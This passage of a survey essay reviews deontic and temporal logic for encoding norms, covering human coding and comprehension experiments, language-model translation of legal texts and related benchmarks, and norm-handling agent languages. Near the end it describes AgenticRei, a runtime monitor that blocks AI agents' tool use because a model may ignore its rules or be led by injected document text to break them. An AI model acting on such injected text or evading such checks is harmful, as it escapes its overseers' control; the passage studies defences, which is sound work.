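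Coders still reached contradictory conclusions about one of the stories. Alberto has mistreated his brother Mario for years. Mario buys arsenic, mixes it into Alberto's food and kills him. Under the Criminal Code, homicide carries at least 21 years in prison, and life imprisonment if the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. One coder argued that the years of abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that could offset the use of poison, though probably not the premeditation.

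The printed encoding yields life imprisonment. It includes a rule that there was premeditation if Mario bought arsenic and poisoned Alberto with it. A court would have to weigh evidence on whether there was premeditation, but the coder settled this before the program derived anything. In a simpler story about a company that agrees to sell a woman some knives, all the coders agreed that there had been a sale.

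Governatori, who helped develop DDL, is an author of all three encoding studies, but the studies report unfavourable results in detail. They suggest that people need training, a shared vocabulary and a lot of time to encode norms alike, and that people may still disagree about the law afterwards.

### Misreading "until" and forgetting "always"

The experiments on reading used temporal logic, and none asked people to interpret O or P. The results may still be relevant because the two logics have a similar structure. Op requires p to be true in every ideal alternative, and Gp in linear temporal logic (LTL) requires p to be true now and at every later moment. Readers of either formula have to consider every case, not just a typical one.

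LTL also has F for "now or at some later moment", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". (This F is unrelated to the F for "forbidden".) Engineers use LTL to specify how software and robots should behave. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the roboticist nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. Edmonds suspected much the same situation at RASTA.

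The researchers first collected questions and answers from 90 students on a logic course, then tested the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings on three further groups. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
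| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

These figures probably overstate how often people make mistakes with everyday formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. But the formulas were short and every participant had some training, which may have made mistakes less common.

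Participants often misread U, the LTL operator for "until". For example, the rule "the taxi keeps its doors locked until the passenger pays" is written l U p. This formula is false if the passenger never pays, even if the doors stay locked for ever, because U requires its second part to become true eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this requirement. The formula therefore settles whether the passenger must eventually pay, which the English rule leaves open, but many readers would not notice.

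When people wrote formulas, the operator they most often left out was G, which means "always". Suppose the city must fine a taxi at the moment after it speeds, whenever that happens. If s means "the taxi is speeding" and f means "the city fines the taxi", the rule is G(s → Xf), where X means "at the next moment". Without G, the formula s → Xf covers speeding only at the first moment, so a taxi that starts speeding a minute later need not be fined. English speakers don't usually have to say "always" in such a rule, because listeners assume it.

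The researchers did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, which is a problem for the argument that a formal language makes people's ideas clear.

### Approving rules for a robot

Translating a formula is easier than judging what would happen if an agent followed it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the harder task with 62 adults, only some of whom knew formal logic. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), whose operators can have time limits such as "at every step from 0 to 30".

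Each participant saw a map of a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's robots, and had to decide whether the blue team would win with every plan that followed the rules. Suppose the rules require a robot to fetch the flag and bring it home in time, but do not require it to avoid its opponents. Some plans that follow these rules will win and others may lose, so the rules do not guarantee a win. A city approving rules for driverless taxis has a similar task, since it needs to know whether a taxi could follow every rule and still do harm.

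Participants could give one of three answers: the rules guarantee a win, no plan can satisfy them, or a plan can satisfy them and still lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approving the rules. Most of their judgements were right when a rule set guaranteed the blue team a win, but most were wrong when it allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were as confident when wrong as when right.

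Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence that people can interpret such formulas. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed or assumed that temporal logic makes systems easier for people to understand. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants played a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. One group only answered. The other two groups also had to draw routes that satisfied the rules, either three winning routes to call the rules valid or one losing route to call them invalid. One of these two groups was also told whether its routes satisfied the rules.

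Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62% for people who only answered, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who also got feedback. These differences were not statistically significant, though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. The researchers excluded eight people who had given up. The second study had fewer possible answers than the first, so the rise in accuracy from 45% to 65% is not evidence of better understanding.

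The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. But the routes people drew fit Siu and colleagues' explanation. When the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied the rules. They had understood the rules well enough to find plans that worked, but had not found the one that failed. One participant imagined the robot was trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for plans that fail. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such plans and show them to people checking the rules.

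### Formulas compared with English

These results would support Edmonds more strongly if people had understood the same rules better in English. Siu and colleagues tested this by presenting some rule sets as formulas, some as decision trees and some as English text. In the English text, each symbol was translated into words and each part of the rule had its own line. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats.

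People therefore struggled not only with unfamiliar symbols but also with working out everything that a set of rules allows, which they had to do in English too. The English version followed the formula piece by piece, so the experiment does not show how people would have done with a paragraph by a good technical writer. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and others on Z, a formal language for specifying software, in which even trained computer scientists sometimes relied on the shortcuts they used for ordinary language, especially when the formulas referred to familiar things.

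Some engineers try to combine the advantages of English and formal logic by writing English sentences from a fixed set of patterns, each with an exact formal meaning. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested one such language on 37 people, most of them computer scientists and requirements engineers. One pattern is "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". Participants looked at diagrams showing when R and S were true and decided whether each diagram satisfied the sentence.

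After the researchers removed one person who misunderstood the task, the 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time, and the ten with some training 79%. The difference was not significant. But experience with formal logic was strongly associated with a higher score, even though participants saw no formulas.

On four of the 68 questions, fewer than one person in five gave the correct answer, a sign of serious misunderstandings that the averages do not show. All four used patterns that begin "once R becomes satisfied". Henkel and colleagues had already noted that this phrase leaves two things unclear: whether it covers a case in which R is true from the start, and whether it applies every time R becomes true or only the first time. In the formal language, it applies every time R changes from false to true, and R being true from the start does not count.

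While preparing the study, Henkel and colleagues discovered that the designers themselves had mistakenly given "after at most 2 seconds" two different meanings. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", the formal definition requires R to stay true from then on. In "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to be true for a moment. They left the inconsistency in to see how people would interpret the two sentences. Without the formal definitions, they could not have said which answers were correct. A depot manager could use diagrams like theirs to check a rule for delivery robots without reading a formula. The manager would look at diagrams of several possible days and mark those on which a robot had broken the rule.

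## Language models as translators of norms and as readers of "must" and "may"

The people who encoded Italian law by hand took about two hours per page. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can do similar work much faster. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used a small model on a consumer graphics card to process 81 pages of university rules in 35 minutes.

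Checking whether the resulting formulas are right is harder, because somebody has to supply the right answers, and the studies below differ in who did this. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken all the ones tested in these studies, so the reported scores do not describe what current models can do, but the difficulties with scoring do not depend on the model.

### From a clause to a set of rules

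Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, translated part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into defeasible deontic logic (DDL). They tried eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. One clause lets a company close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. The procedure goes like this:

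1. Split the text. DeepSeek-R1 divides the code into short passages and breaks up lists of more than two items.
2. Choose the terms. For each passage, a model picks basic statements, such as "there is a complaint" and "the customer consents".
3. Find the conditions and conclusions, and put them into "if ... then" form.
4. Assign the operators. Closing the complaint is forbidden in general and permitted with consent.
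5. Write the rules. Two of them are complaint ⇒ O(¬close) and complaint, consent ⇒ P(close).
6. Check them. The researchers ask whether the rules cover the whole passage, then whether each rule has valid syntax, the right meaning, the right operator, the right conditions and sensible terms.

One prompt with three worked examples covers steps 2 to 5. In step 6, a rule that fails one question automatically fails the later ones. A passage loses half its score if the rules leave something out.

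Horner and colleagues also compared several models' output with 52 rules written by hand for an earlier study. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 44 other passages was among the best. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched a handwritten rule in both conditions and conclusion, so it missed 16 of the 52. The models always chose the right deontic operator in this comparison.

The models were much worse at using terms consistently. The handwritten rules always used "resolvable15Days", but most models switched between names such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". People can see that these mean the same, but a rule whose condition uses one name does not apply when the facts use the other. Cross-references failed for a similar reason. The models created a term for "the company has complied with clause (c)", but none of the rules for clause (c) established it, so the permission that depended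 on it could never arise. When the researchers gave the models a list of earlier terms, the models reused them more often, but also in places where they did not belong.

The procedure also leaves out DDL's superiority relation. Horner and colleagues explain that the text offered few occasions to use it, but the clause about closing complaints is one. If the customer consents, both rules in step 5 apply, and neither the ban nor the permission follows unless somebody adds that the second rule is stronger.

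The handwritten rules were not fully reliable either. Under the code, customers receive certain information if they are unhappy with the timetable or want their complaint treated as urgent. The handwritten rules omit the request for urgency, so models that included it lost marks even though their versions were more complete. The earlier study reported 36 handwritten rules for the same sections, but Horner and colleagues counted 52. They acknowledge that only a court could settle what the code means.

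### Twenty rules about a white line

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, 2026) tested a different set of instructions on traffic law. They had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They instructed the model to state who must do what and when, then describe the scene on the road, and only then write the code. People judged each translation by hand.

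The four-stage prompt produced 15 correct translations. A prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12, and the same kind of prompt with the rules reworded in simplified English produced 11. The results of the first two prompts differed on only five rules. The four-stage prompt did better on four of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In one error, the model wrote "and" for "or" when describing a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. It also kept vague terms vague, turning a safe distance into a term such as "safe_distance" without specifying a number of metres. Writing a letter for "returns the battery" likewise doesn't define returning. Rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans, because ordinary Prolog has no operators for time.

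Even an approved translation can be awkward to use. Zin and colleagues give a clause for the rule that a driver must not use the oncoming lane to overtake across a solid white line. The clause prohibits overtaking if several conditions hold, one of which is that the driver overtakes by using the oncoming lane. A taxi that is still deciding what to do has no such fact in its database, so it cannot derive the ban unless its programmer first adds the planned manoeuvre as if it were happening. The depot's robots faced the same drawback of narrow scope when they were planning.

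*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another kind of error, in which GPT-4 wrote a classification directly into a rule instead of putting it in a separate definition. If ten rules about employees each contain their own test of who counts as an employee, anyone who changes the definition has to find and correct all ten.

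### Models that check other models

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking between models and people. For each article of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, one AI agent writes a 200- to 300-word story that ends in a yes-or-no legal question. The agent also writes a rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts from the story. An ordinary program then applies the rule to the facts to compute the answer.

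Four other agents each score the result from 0 to 100, one for the story, one for the form of the rule, one for the logic and one for the law. The first agent revises its work until the average passes 70, and then people review it. Using an average is risky because a rule that scores 100 for story, form and logic but only 10 for law would pass with 77.5. The logic check can't catch the legal errors, because it only confirms that the answer follows from a rule and facts that the first agent wrote. The human reviewers therefore have to catch them.

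Nguyen and colleagues found that the models did well when a provision explicitly stated the conditions that trigger it. They did badly on rights without exceptions, narrow exceptions, violations by failing to act, and the difference between having a right and the procedure for using it. For example, a company may ask people to prove their identity before it sends them their data. A formula that makes this proof a condition of the right itself implies that people who have not yet proved their identity have no right to their data. The formula is consistent and a computer can run it, but it gets the law wrong. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the choice of what to represent rather than to faulty logic.

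*Know Your Limits*, another 2026 paper on legal texts, also identifies translation into logic as the main bottleneck and leaves ambiguous passages to lawyers. Its models translated the texts into first-order logic, which lost some distinctions between kinds of norm. The paper suggests deontic logic as a remedy.

### Whether three operators are enough

PolicyKG, the system that processed the 81 pages, does use deontic operators. It processed five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand, which contain 1,663 sentences. A small open model, Mistral 7B, labelled each sentence likely to contain a rule as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule, and found 443 rules. It then wrote each rule as a first-order formula with O, P or F. For example, "Students must register before classes begin" became ∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))). A fixed template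 turned the formula into a test on the institute's records that reports any student without a registration.

One of the researchers labelled all the sentences as the reference answers, and two other people checked a sample of 50. The model's label was right for 385 of the 443 rules, or 86.9%. Labelling every rule an obligation would have scored 69.5%. A simple statistical classifier trained on the institute's labelled sentences scored 90.3%.

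| Correct label | Rules | Labelled correctly by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 |
| Permission | 75 | 49 |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 |

The model had the most trouble with permissions and labelled 22 of them as obligations. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute this to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. The researchers had also misread "may" themselves, and they later corrected 12 of their own labels, including those for two sentences in which "may not" expressed a ban.

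The model did much worse on 200 clauses from leases. These clauses often give permission with the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", but the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation, so it missed nearly all the permissions. Kaewsawee and colleagues expect to fix this with a new vocabulary list for leases. But their system uses such a list only at the last stage, after the model has chosen the operator, so they would have to use it earlier.

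The vocabulary list helped the model use the official names for properties. On 15 rules from the GDPR, it did so 11 times with the list and once without it. Human coders had also agreed far more often once they had a common list of terms.

Kaewsawee and colleagues then asked whether first-order logic with the three operators is enough for a real body of rules. A program searched the sentences and formulas for six signs that a rule needed higher-order logic, in which "all" and "some" can also range over properties and relations. The first author read the 92 rules for which the model had failed to produce a valid formula, mostly because the sentences were long or contained several clauses. Neither the program nor the first author found a rule that needed higher-order logic. If the 443 rules were a random sample and the audit missed nothing, the true share of rules that need it would very probably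 be below 0.67%.

The prompt asked for first-order formulas, so finding no higher-order ones among the 351 valid formulas is not very surprising and is weak evidence. First-order logic can also treat almost anything as an object, as the standard translation of SDL does with worlds, so a sentence about "all rules in this handbook" does not need higher-order logic.

The audit also did not test whether O, P and F handle exceptions and violations. One of the institute's rules allows the registrar to waive a course requirement for hardship. PolicyKG records in a note that one rule overrides another, but a separate program has to act on the note. Kaewsawee and colleagues acknowledge that SDL handles such exceptions awkwardly. They adopt its axioms, but no step they describe uses K or D to derive anything. The operators are labels that determine which kind of test the template produces.

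This may explain why a slip in the definition did no harm. Kaewsawee and colleagues allow O, P and F to apply only to closed formulas, which rules out the "quantifying in" that McCarthy expected to be a nuisance. Their formula about registration breaks this restriction, because the x inside O is bound by a ∀x outside it.

### Answering directly or through a program

One way to test a translation without a reference formula is to see whether it leads to the right answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about US taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. The correct answers came from existing sets of questions and, for immigration, from officials' decisions. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog programs for a computer to run. The programs did not have to use deontic operators, so this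 tests formalising norms in general.

The table shows the percentage of correct amounts on the hardest tax and baggage questions. The last column is for prompts that included worked examples.

| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, program | Baggage, direct | Baggage, program | Baggage, program with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
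| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

Writing a program helped three of the models on the tax questions and hurt the fourth, but with only 35 questions, the margins of error are about 15 points either way. On the baggage questions, the large gains came when the models were given examples. The airline's policy was the same in every question, so an example probably showed the model how to encode much of the policy it needed.

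Many of the wrong programs ran without an error message, so a working program is not enough to show that the translation is correct. The reference programs that Dou and colleagues published have a similar weakness. A model wrote them, and the researchers kept those that ran and produced the right answer. A program can pass this test for the wrong reasons, for instance if it ignores an exception that does not matter in that case.

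Results also depend on the set-up. A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models use software tools to search the text of the law and run calculations. With its reasoning setting turned off, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax questions rose from 30% to 60%. The score of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%.

### Marking an answer about the letter

Models may also have to reason about duties in ordinary English, without formulas. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Phi-4 on 640 short inferences about obligation and permission, which followed 11 patterns. The models had to judge whether a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", supported a conclusion, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting".

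For eight of the patterns, the researchers took the right answer from SDL. For the other three they followed human intuition, which goes against SDL:

| Inference | SDL | Answer marked as correct |
|---|---|---|
| You must mail the letter, so you must mail it or burn it | follows | does not follow |
| You may have tea, so you may have tea or coffee | follows | does not follow |
| You may have tea or coffee, so you may have tea | does not follow | follows |

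The first is Ross's inference, and the other two concern free choice. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o accepted Ross's inference in 24 of 40 questions, which the researchers marked as wrong. With one worked example of each pattern, it rejected the inference all 40 times. But one of those was the letter example itself, with the answer that the conclusion does not follow, so GPT-4o may have learned only which answer the researchers wanted.

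These three patterns account for 160 of the 640 questions, so the choice of marking scheme matters a great deal. The published results are detailed enough to mark GPT-4o's answers again by SDL:

| Marking scheme | GPT-4o without examples | GPT-4o with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition for the three disputed patterns | 84.2% | 97.0% |
| SDL for all 11 patterns | 76.7% | 72.0% |
| Only the eight undisputed patterns | 90.6% | 96.0% |

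The examples made GPT-4o much better when its answers were scored by the researchers' scheme, but worse when they were scored by SDL. Neither scheme is right for every purpose. A model should accept Ross's inference if its task is to predict what an SDL theorem prover will derive. But if it has to tell a delivery robot what would count as obeying an order, it should not offer burning the letter as an option. Test designers therefore need to specify which of these tasks they are testing for. A model's answers on the eight patterns where the two schemes agree are better evidence of whether it reasons well.

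Even among those eight, one result depends on how the researchers put a formula into English. GPT-4o often rejected the step from obligation to permission, Op → Pp (axiom D), and got 34 of 60 such questions right without examples. Yet it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", and Ozeki and colleagues call this difference an inconsistency. In one question, GPT-4o had to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". It answered no, on the grounds that "can choose to" means the action is optional, which is a reasonable reading. In SDL, an optional action is one that an agent may do and may also omit, Pp ∧ P¬p. This does not follow from a duty, so the fault here lay in the researchers' translation rather than in GPT-4o's logic.

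Other errors were real, because they depended on whether the sentences agreed with common sense, which doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows. Without examples, GPT-4o got 94% of the questions right when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they went against it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People show the same bias.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a further skill, finding violations, with a puzzle that psychologists give to people. The rule is that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. Four cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving", and the task is to pick the ones that could reveal a violation. The correct cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Only three of nine open models chose them, but the paper prints this question as an example of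 an error, so the score is not typical.

### The word "must"

The mistakes with "shall" in leases suggest that some models react to single words more than to whole sentences. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested this in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. They took hundreds of everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and several open ones, whether each sentence was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic.

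Park and colleagues count these answers as errors because nobody has a duty to play with toy cars. They also asked 100 people to rate how strongly some of the sentences implied an obligation, up to a maximum of 5. Adding "must" to the everyday sentences raised the average human rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's average from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o was much more sensitive to the word, but the human average also rose past the middle of the scale, so the human ratings do not clearly support counting every "yes" as an error.

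The question put to the models is also ambiguous. "I must play with the boy's cars" expresses an obligation, whether or not the speaker has one. Someone translating it into deontic logic should write O in front of "I play with the boy's cars", and would be right to call the sentence deontic. But to decide what the speaker actually has to do, they should ask where the duty comes from. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must", while other models' answers still depended on whether "must" appeared.

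The researchers also reduced the effect without retraining the models, by putting four labelled examples in the prompt and asking for reasons. On average, six models classified 88% of everyday sentences with "must" or a similar word as obligations before this change and 28% after it. The models still recognised 95% of the sentences that the researchers regarded as real obligations, such as those about a person's duties at work.

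In their last test, Park and colleagues described 110 situations in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the day of a promised volunteer shift, and asked models whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" made little difference to the answers, although it had a strong effect when models classified a single sentence.

When giving advice, language models use words such as "must", "should" and "have to" less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap*, a 2026 study of eleven models, found that human advisers used them about 50 times in every 10,000 words, and the models between 13 and 34 times. A model asked to draft rules for a depot may therefore word them more softly than a human drafter would, so the person who asked should check that each duty still reads as a duty before anyone translates it into a formula.

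## What deontic logic does in working agent systems

Even after someone has translated a norm into a formula and checked the translation, the formula is useful in a working system only if a program uses it, for example to derive a duty, find a violation or stop an action. Edmonds would accept a working system as evidence that a logic helps designers. But a system can work even if its logic contributed little, so it also matters whether English rules or ordinary code would have done the same job.

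### What the agent languages took from the logics

Dignum and Sonenberg's main example of a logic that led to software is KARO. Dignum says his group was basing the agent language 3APL directly on it. In *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer use KARO to reason about what agents know, what they are able to do and what would happen if they did it.

*Agent Programming in 3APL*, by Hindriks, De Boer and colleagues, presents the idea behind the language as a metaphor in which the programmer views a program as an agent that has beliefs and goals and bases its decisions on them. Van der Hoek and Meyer co-wrote the paper, so some of the same people worked on both the logic and the language. But a programmer can use this metaphor without knowing any axioms, and Edmonds makes a similar point about BDI languages.

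A program can treat belief very differently from a modal logic. In the simplified 3APL that Alechina (2012) uses for teaching in *Reasoning about plan revision*, beliefs are a set of basic statements without "not" or "or", and the program checks whether a statement is in the set. Suppose a taxi believes that it has hit a car (c) or a bicycle (b), but doesn't know which. Modal logic can express this as B(c ∨ b) ∧ ¬Bc ∧ ¬Bb. The set can contain c, b, both or neither, and none of these describes what the taxi believes. Full 3APL allows richer beliefs, which are mainly what Alechina simplified. But researchers were still working out a programming language that formally matched much of KARO in 2007, which suggests that 3APL did not.

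According to Anand Rao (1996), who co-wrote the most influential BDI logic, proving theorems and checking models in these logics was too complex, so BDI systems tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions "as data structures, rather than as modal operators". Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, had already written that theories and implementations were developing in parallel with little or no connection. Edmonds's review reports that Wooldridge also regretted how weak the connection was. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, still concluded that "neither fertilized the other".

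These authors all work on the logics and had no reason to play down the logics' influence. Edmonds was largely right about BDI. Dignum may still be right that KARO inspired 3APL, but inspiration is a weaker connection than "directly based on". His other example, ConGolog, comes from the situation calculus, which McCarthy introduced and which does not use modal operators.

Logic has had a clearer use in verifying programs written in an existing agent language. In *A Logic of Agent Programs*, Alechina et al. construct a version of dynamic logic for a fragment of 3APL. They prove that the models of the logic correspond to what the programs do, translate programs into formulas, and verify a simple example. With such a logic, a designer might prove that after every possible run of a delivery robot's program, the robot believes that it has returned its battery. Test runs could not establish this,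 because the next run might be different. The proof uses operators for actions, beliefs and goals, but none for duties.

### One norm in a rescue robot

Some agent programs handle norms. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) defines a mechanism for agents that join a group whose norms their designers did not know. Its example is a norm that requires a rescue robot, after entering a room, to send the other agents a message before it leaves.

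They write the norm in linear temporal logic and split it into rules that a program can check one step at a time. To do this, they add a marker, w, which means that the message is still outstanding. When the robot enters a room, it must either send the message or set w. While w is set, the robot may not leave at the next step, and must either send the message then or keep w set. Suppose the robot's own program is to enter, search and leave. The mechanism works like this:

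1. The robot decides whether to adopt the norm. The rest of the mechanism assumes that it has.
2. It enters a room without sending a message, so w is set.
3. Its program chooses to search. This breaks no rule, so the robot searches, and w stays set.
4. Its program chooses to leave, which w rules out. If the program offers no other action that complies with the norm, the robot may take any action that is possible and complies, such as sending the message.
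5. Once it has sent the message, it can clear w and leave.

The rules don't oblige the robot to send the message at step 4. It could stay in the room forever with w set without violating the norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues left out rules requiring something to happen eventually, because a program cannot check those one step at a time.

The mechanism also checks only one step ahead, which saves computing time but can let the robot reach a state where its norms conflict. Suppose one norm requires a robot that has entered a laboratory to report by radio at the next step, and another forbids using a radio there. Entering breaks neither norm, so the mechanism allows it, but the robot then cannot comply with both. It could have complied by staying outside. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent can always comply if and only if it can never reach such a conflict, and they identify kinds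 of norms that are safe to combine. Neither prose nor a test run could provide these general results.

But the results do not depend on deontic logic. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain that temporal deontic logics are for working out which norms are in force, whereas the formulas in their paper directly describe what the agent should do. Once the robot has adopted a norm, the mechanism treats it as a constraint. If the norm is still violated, a separate part of the agent has to respond. They do not cover the logic of contrary-to-duty obligations.

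### Violations and sanctions

Other languages cover what happens after a violation, and *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) surveys several of them. In one, 2OPL, a program separate from the agents repeatedly observes what they do, works out the effects, and imposes sanctions for any violations. If a taxi drives at 70 km/h where the limit is 50, the program records that the taxi is speeding and fines it. A designer can also use 2OPL to make a violation impossible. Two other systems in the survey, AMELI and S-MOISE+, can only make violations impossible, so their "norms" are constraints.

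A companion language, N-2APL, is for programming the agents themselves. Its agents weigh their goals against their norms, deadlines and sanctions. An agent violates a norm and accepts the sanction if complying would make a more important goal impossible. For example, a taxi taking a patient to hospital could choose to speed and pay the fine.

In 2OPL, the logic is in the definition of the language, which gives a complete formal account of what each program does. People can therefore verify properties of a set of norms and sanctions before using it. The running system mostly performs ordinary operations, such as updating records and comparing priorities. "Obligation" is a construct in the programming language, and the program can detect that a taxi doing 70 has broken a limit of 50 without using SDL's axioms.

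Deontic logic is better suited to checking rules for conflicts before anyone uses them. For example, a city might check whether its traffic rules could require a driver both to give way and not to give way. Alechina and colleagues describe two languages for such checks. CL has its own operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and its own conflict checker. FL is built on linear temporal logic and has no basic deontic operators, so it can use model checkers that software engineers have been improving for decades. It is easy to express in CL that a borrowed book must eventually be returned, but hard to handle cases where somebody borrows several books and returns them separately. At the time of the survey, both languages had been tried only on fairly small cases, and the survey reports no test comparing them. Such a test would help to show whether deontic operators make conflicts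 easier to find.

### Policies for agents built on language models

Agents built on language models make enforcement more urgent, because a model may ignore a rule in its instructions, or text in a document may lead it to break one. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in a separate program, AgenticRei. Whenever an agent tries to use a software tool or send a message to another agent, the program intercepts the attempt and identifies who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. It then checks the rules and allows or blocks the action. The action is also blocked if no rule permits it or if the program fails.

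Businesses already use policy languages such as Rego and Cedar to permit or deny actions. AgenticRei builds on an older policy language, Rei, which adds several things:

- Permissions can carry duties. An agent may install software on a company computer, but it then has to notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei records a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it.
- Waivers can cancel duties. A payments agent has to report certain transactions to the US authorities within 15 days, unless the other party is legally exempt.
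- One named rule can take priority over another. No agent may export regulated data, but an agent with approval from a particular compliance authority may, because the policy ranks this permission above the ban.
- Rules apply to whole classes. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results as soon as somebody classifies them as such information.

AgenticRei enforces bans as constraints, so the agent cannot carry out a blocked action. Duties remain norms, because AgenticRei adds the text of the duty to the result the agent gets back, and the agent may or may not act on it. The system tracks the deadline but cannot yet reliably verify that the agent has done its duty. Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed receipts for this, for example from the office that receives the reports.

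The evaluation of AgenticRei consists of five example policies and a preliminary speed test on one computer. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between programs. The paper does not report how the speed changes with the number of rules, and the prototype only simulates the checks on whether an approval is genuine. The paper compares AgenticRei with other policy languages by argument. For example, it says that Rego has no construct for duties, but acknowledges that a policy author can get around this by writing separate rules to check whether something has happened. To find out whether AgenticRei is better than Rego, somebody would have to give programmers the same policies to write in both languages and count the errors.

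### A duty that the system may block

AgenticRei uses deontic terms as labels, as PolicyKG does. It uses no modal logic, so it has no possible worlds and none of SDL's axioms. Each permission or prohibition is a record that lists an agent, an action and some conditions. The program infers that a genetic test result is protected health information, finds the rules that match a request and checks which has priority.

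The printed policy on installing software permits the installation and attaches a duty to notify the security officer. But it blocks everything it does not explicitly permit, and it contains no permission to notify anyone. AgenticRei intercepts messages as well as other actions, so the policy, read literally, obliges the agent to send a notification and then blocks it. A program that checked policies against axiom D, Op → Pp, would find the problem before anyone used the policy, and the author could fix it by adding one permission.

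The printed policy on payments also differs from its English description. The description says that high-value payments need approval from the treasury and that payments above a legal threshold must be reported. But the policy's only permission requires treasury approval for any amount, and its default blocks everything else. An agent following it would need approval for even a small payment, and would have to report every approved payment unless the other party was exempt. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and testing the policy on a $10 payment would have revealed them. Writing the policy in an exact language made the mistakes possible to find but did not prevent them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that Rei lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance.

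### Norms that depend on what a taxi believes

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) makes substantial use of modal operators, but mostly for belief ("doxastic" means "about belief"). Its deontic part further restricts a weak deontic logic by the philosopher Brian Chellas. O and F may apply to a basic statement or to another norm, but not to a combination such as "return the battery or pay".

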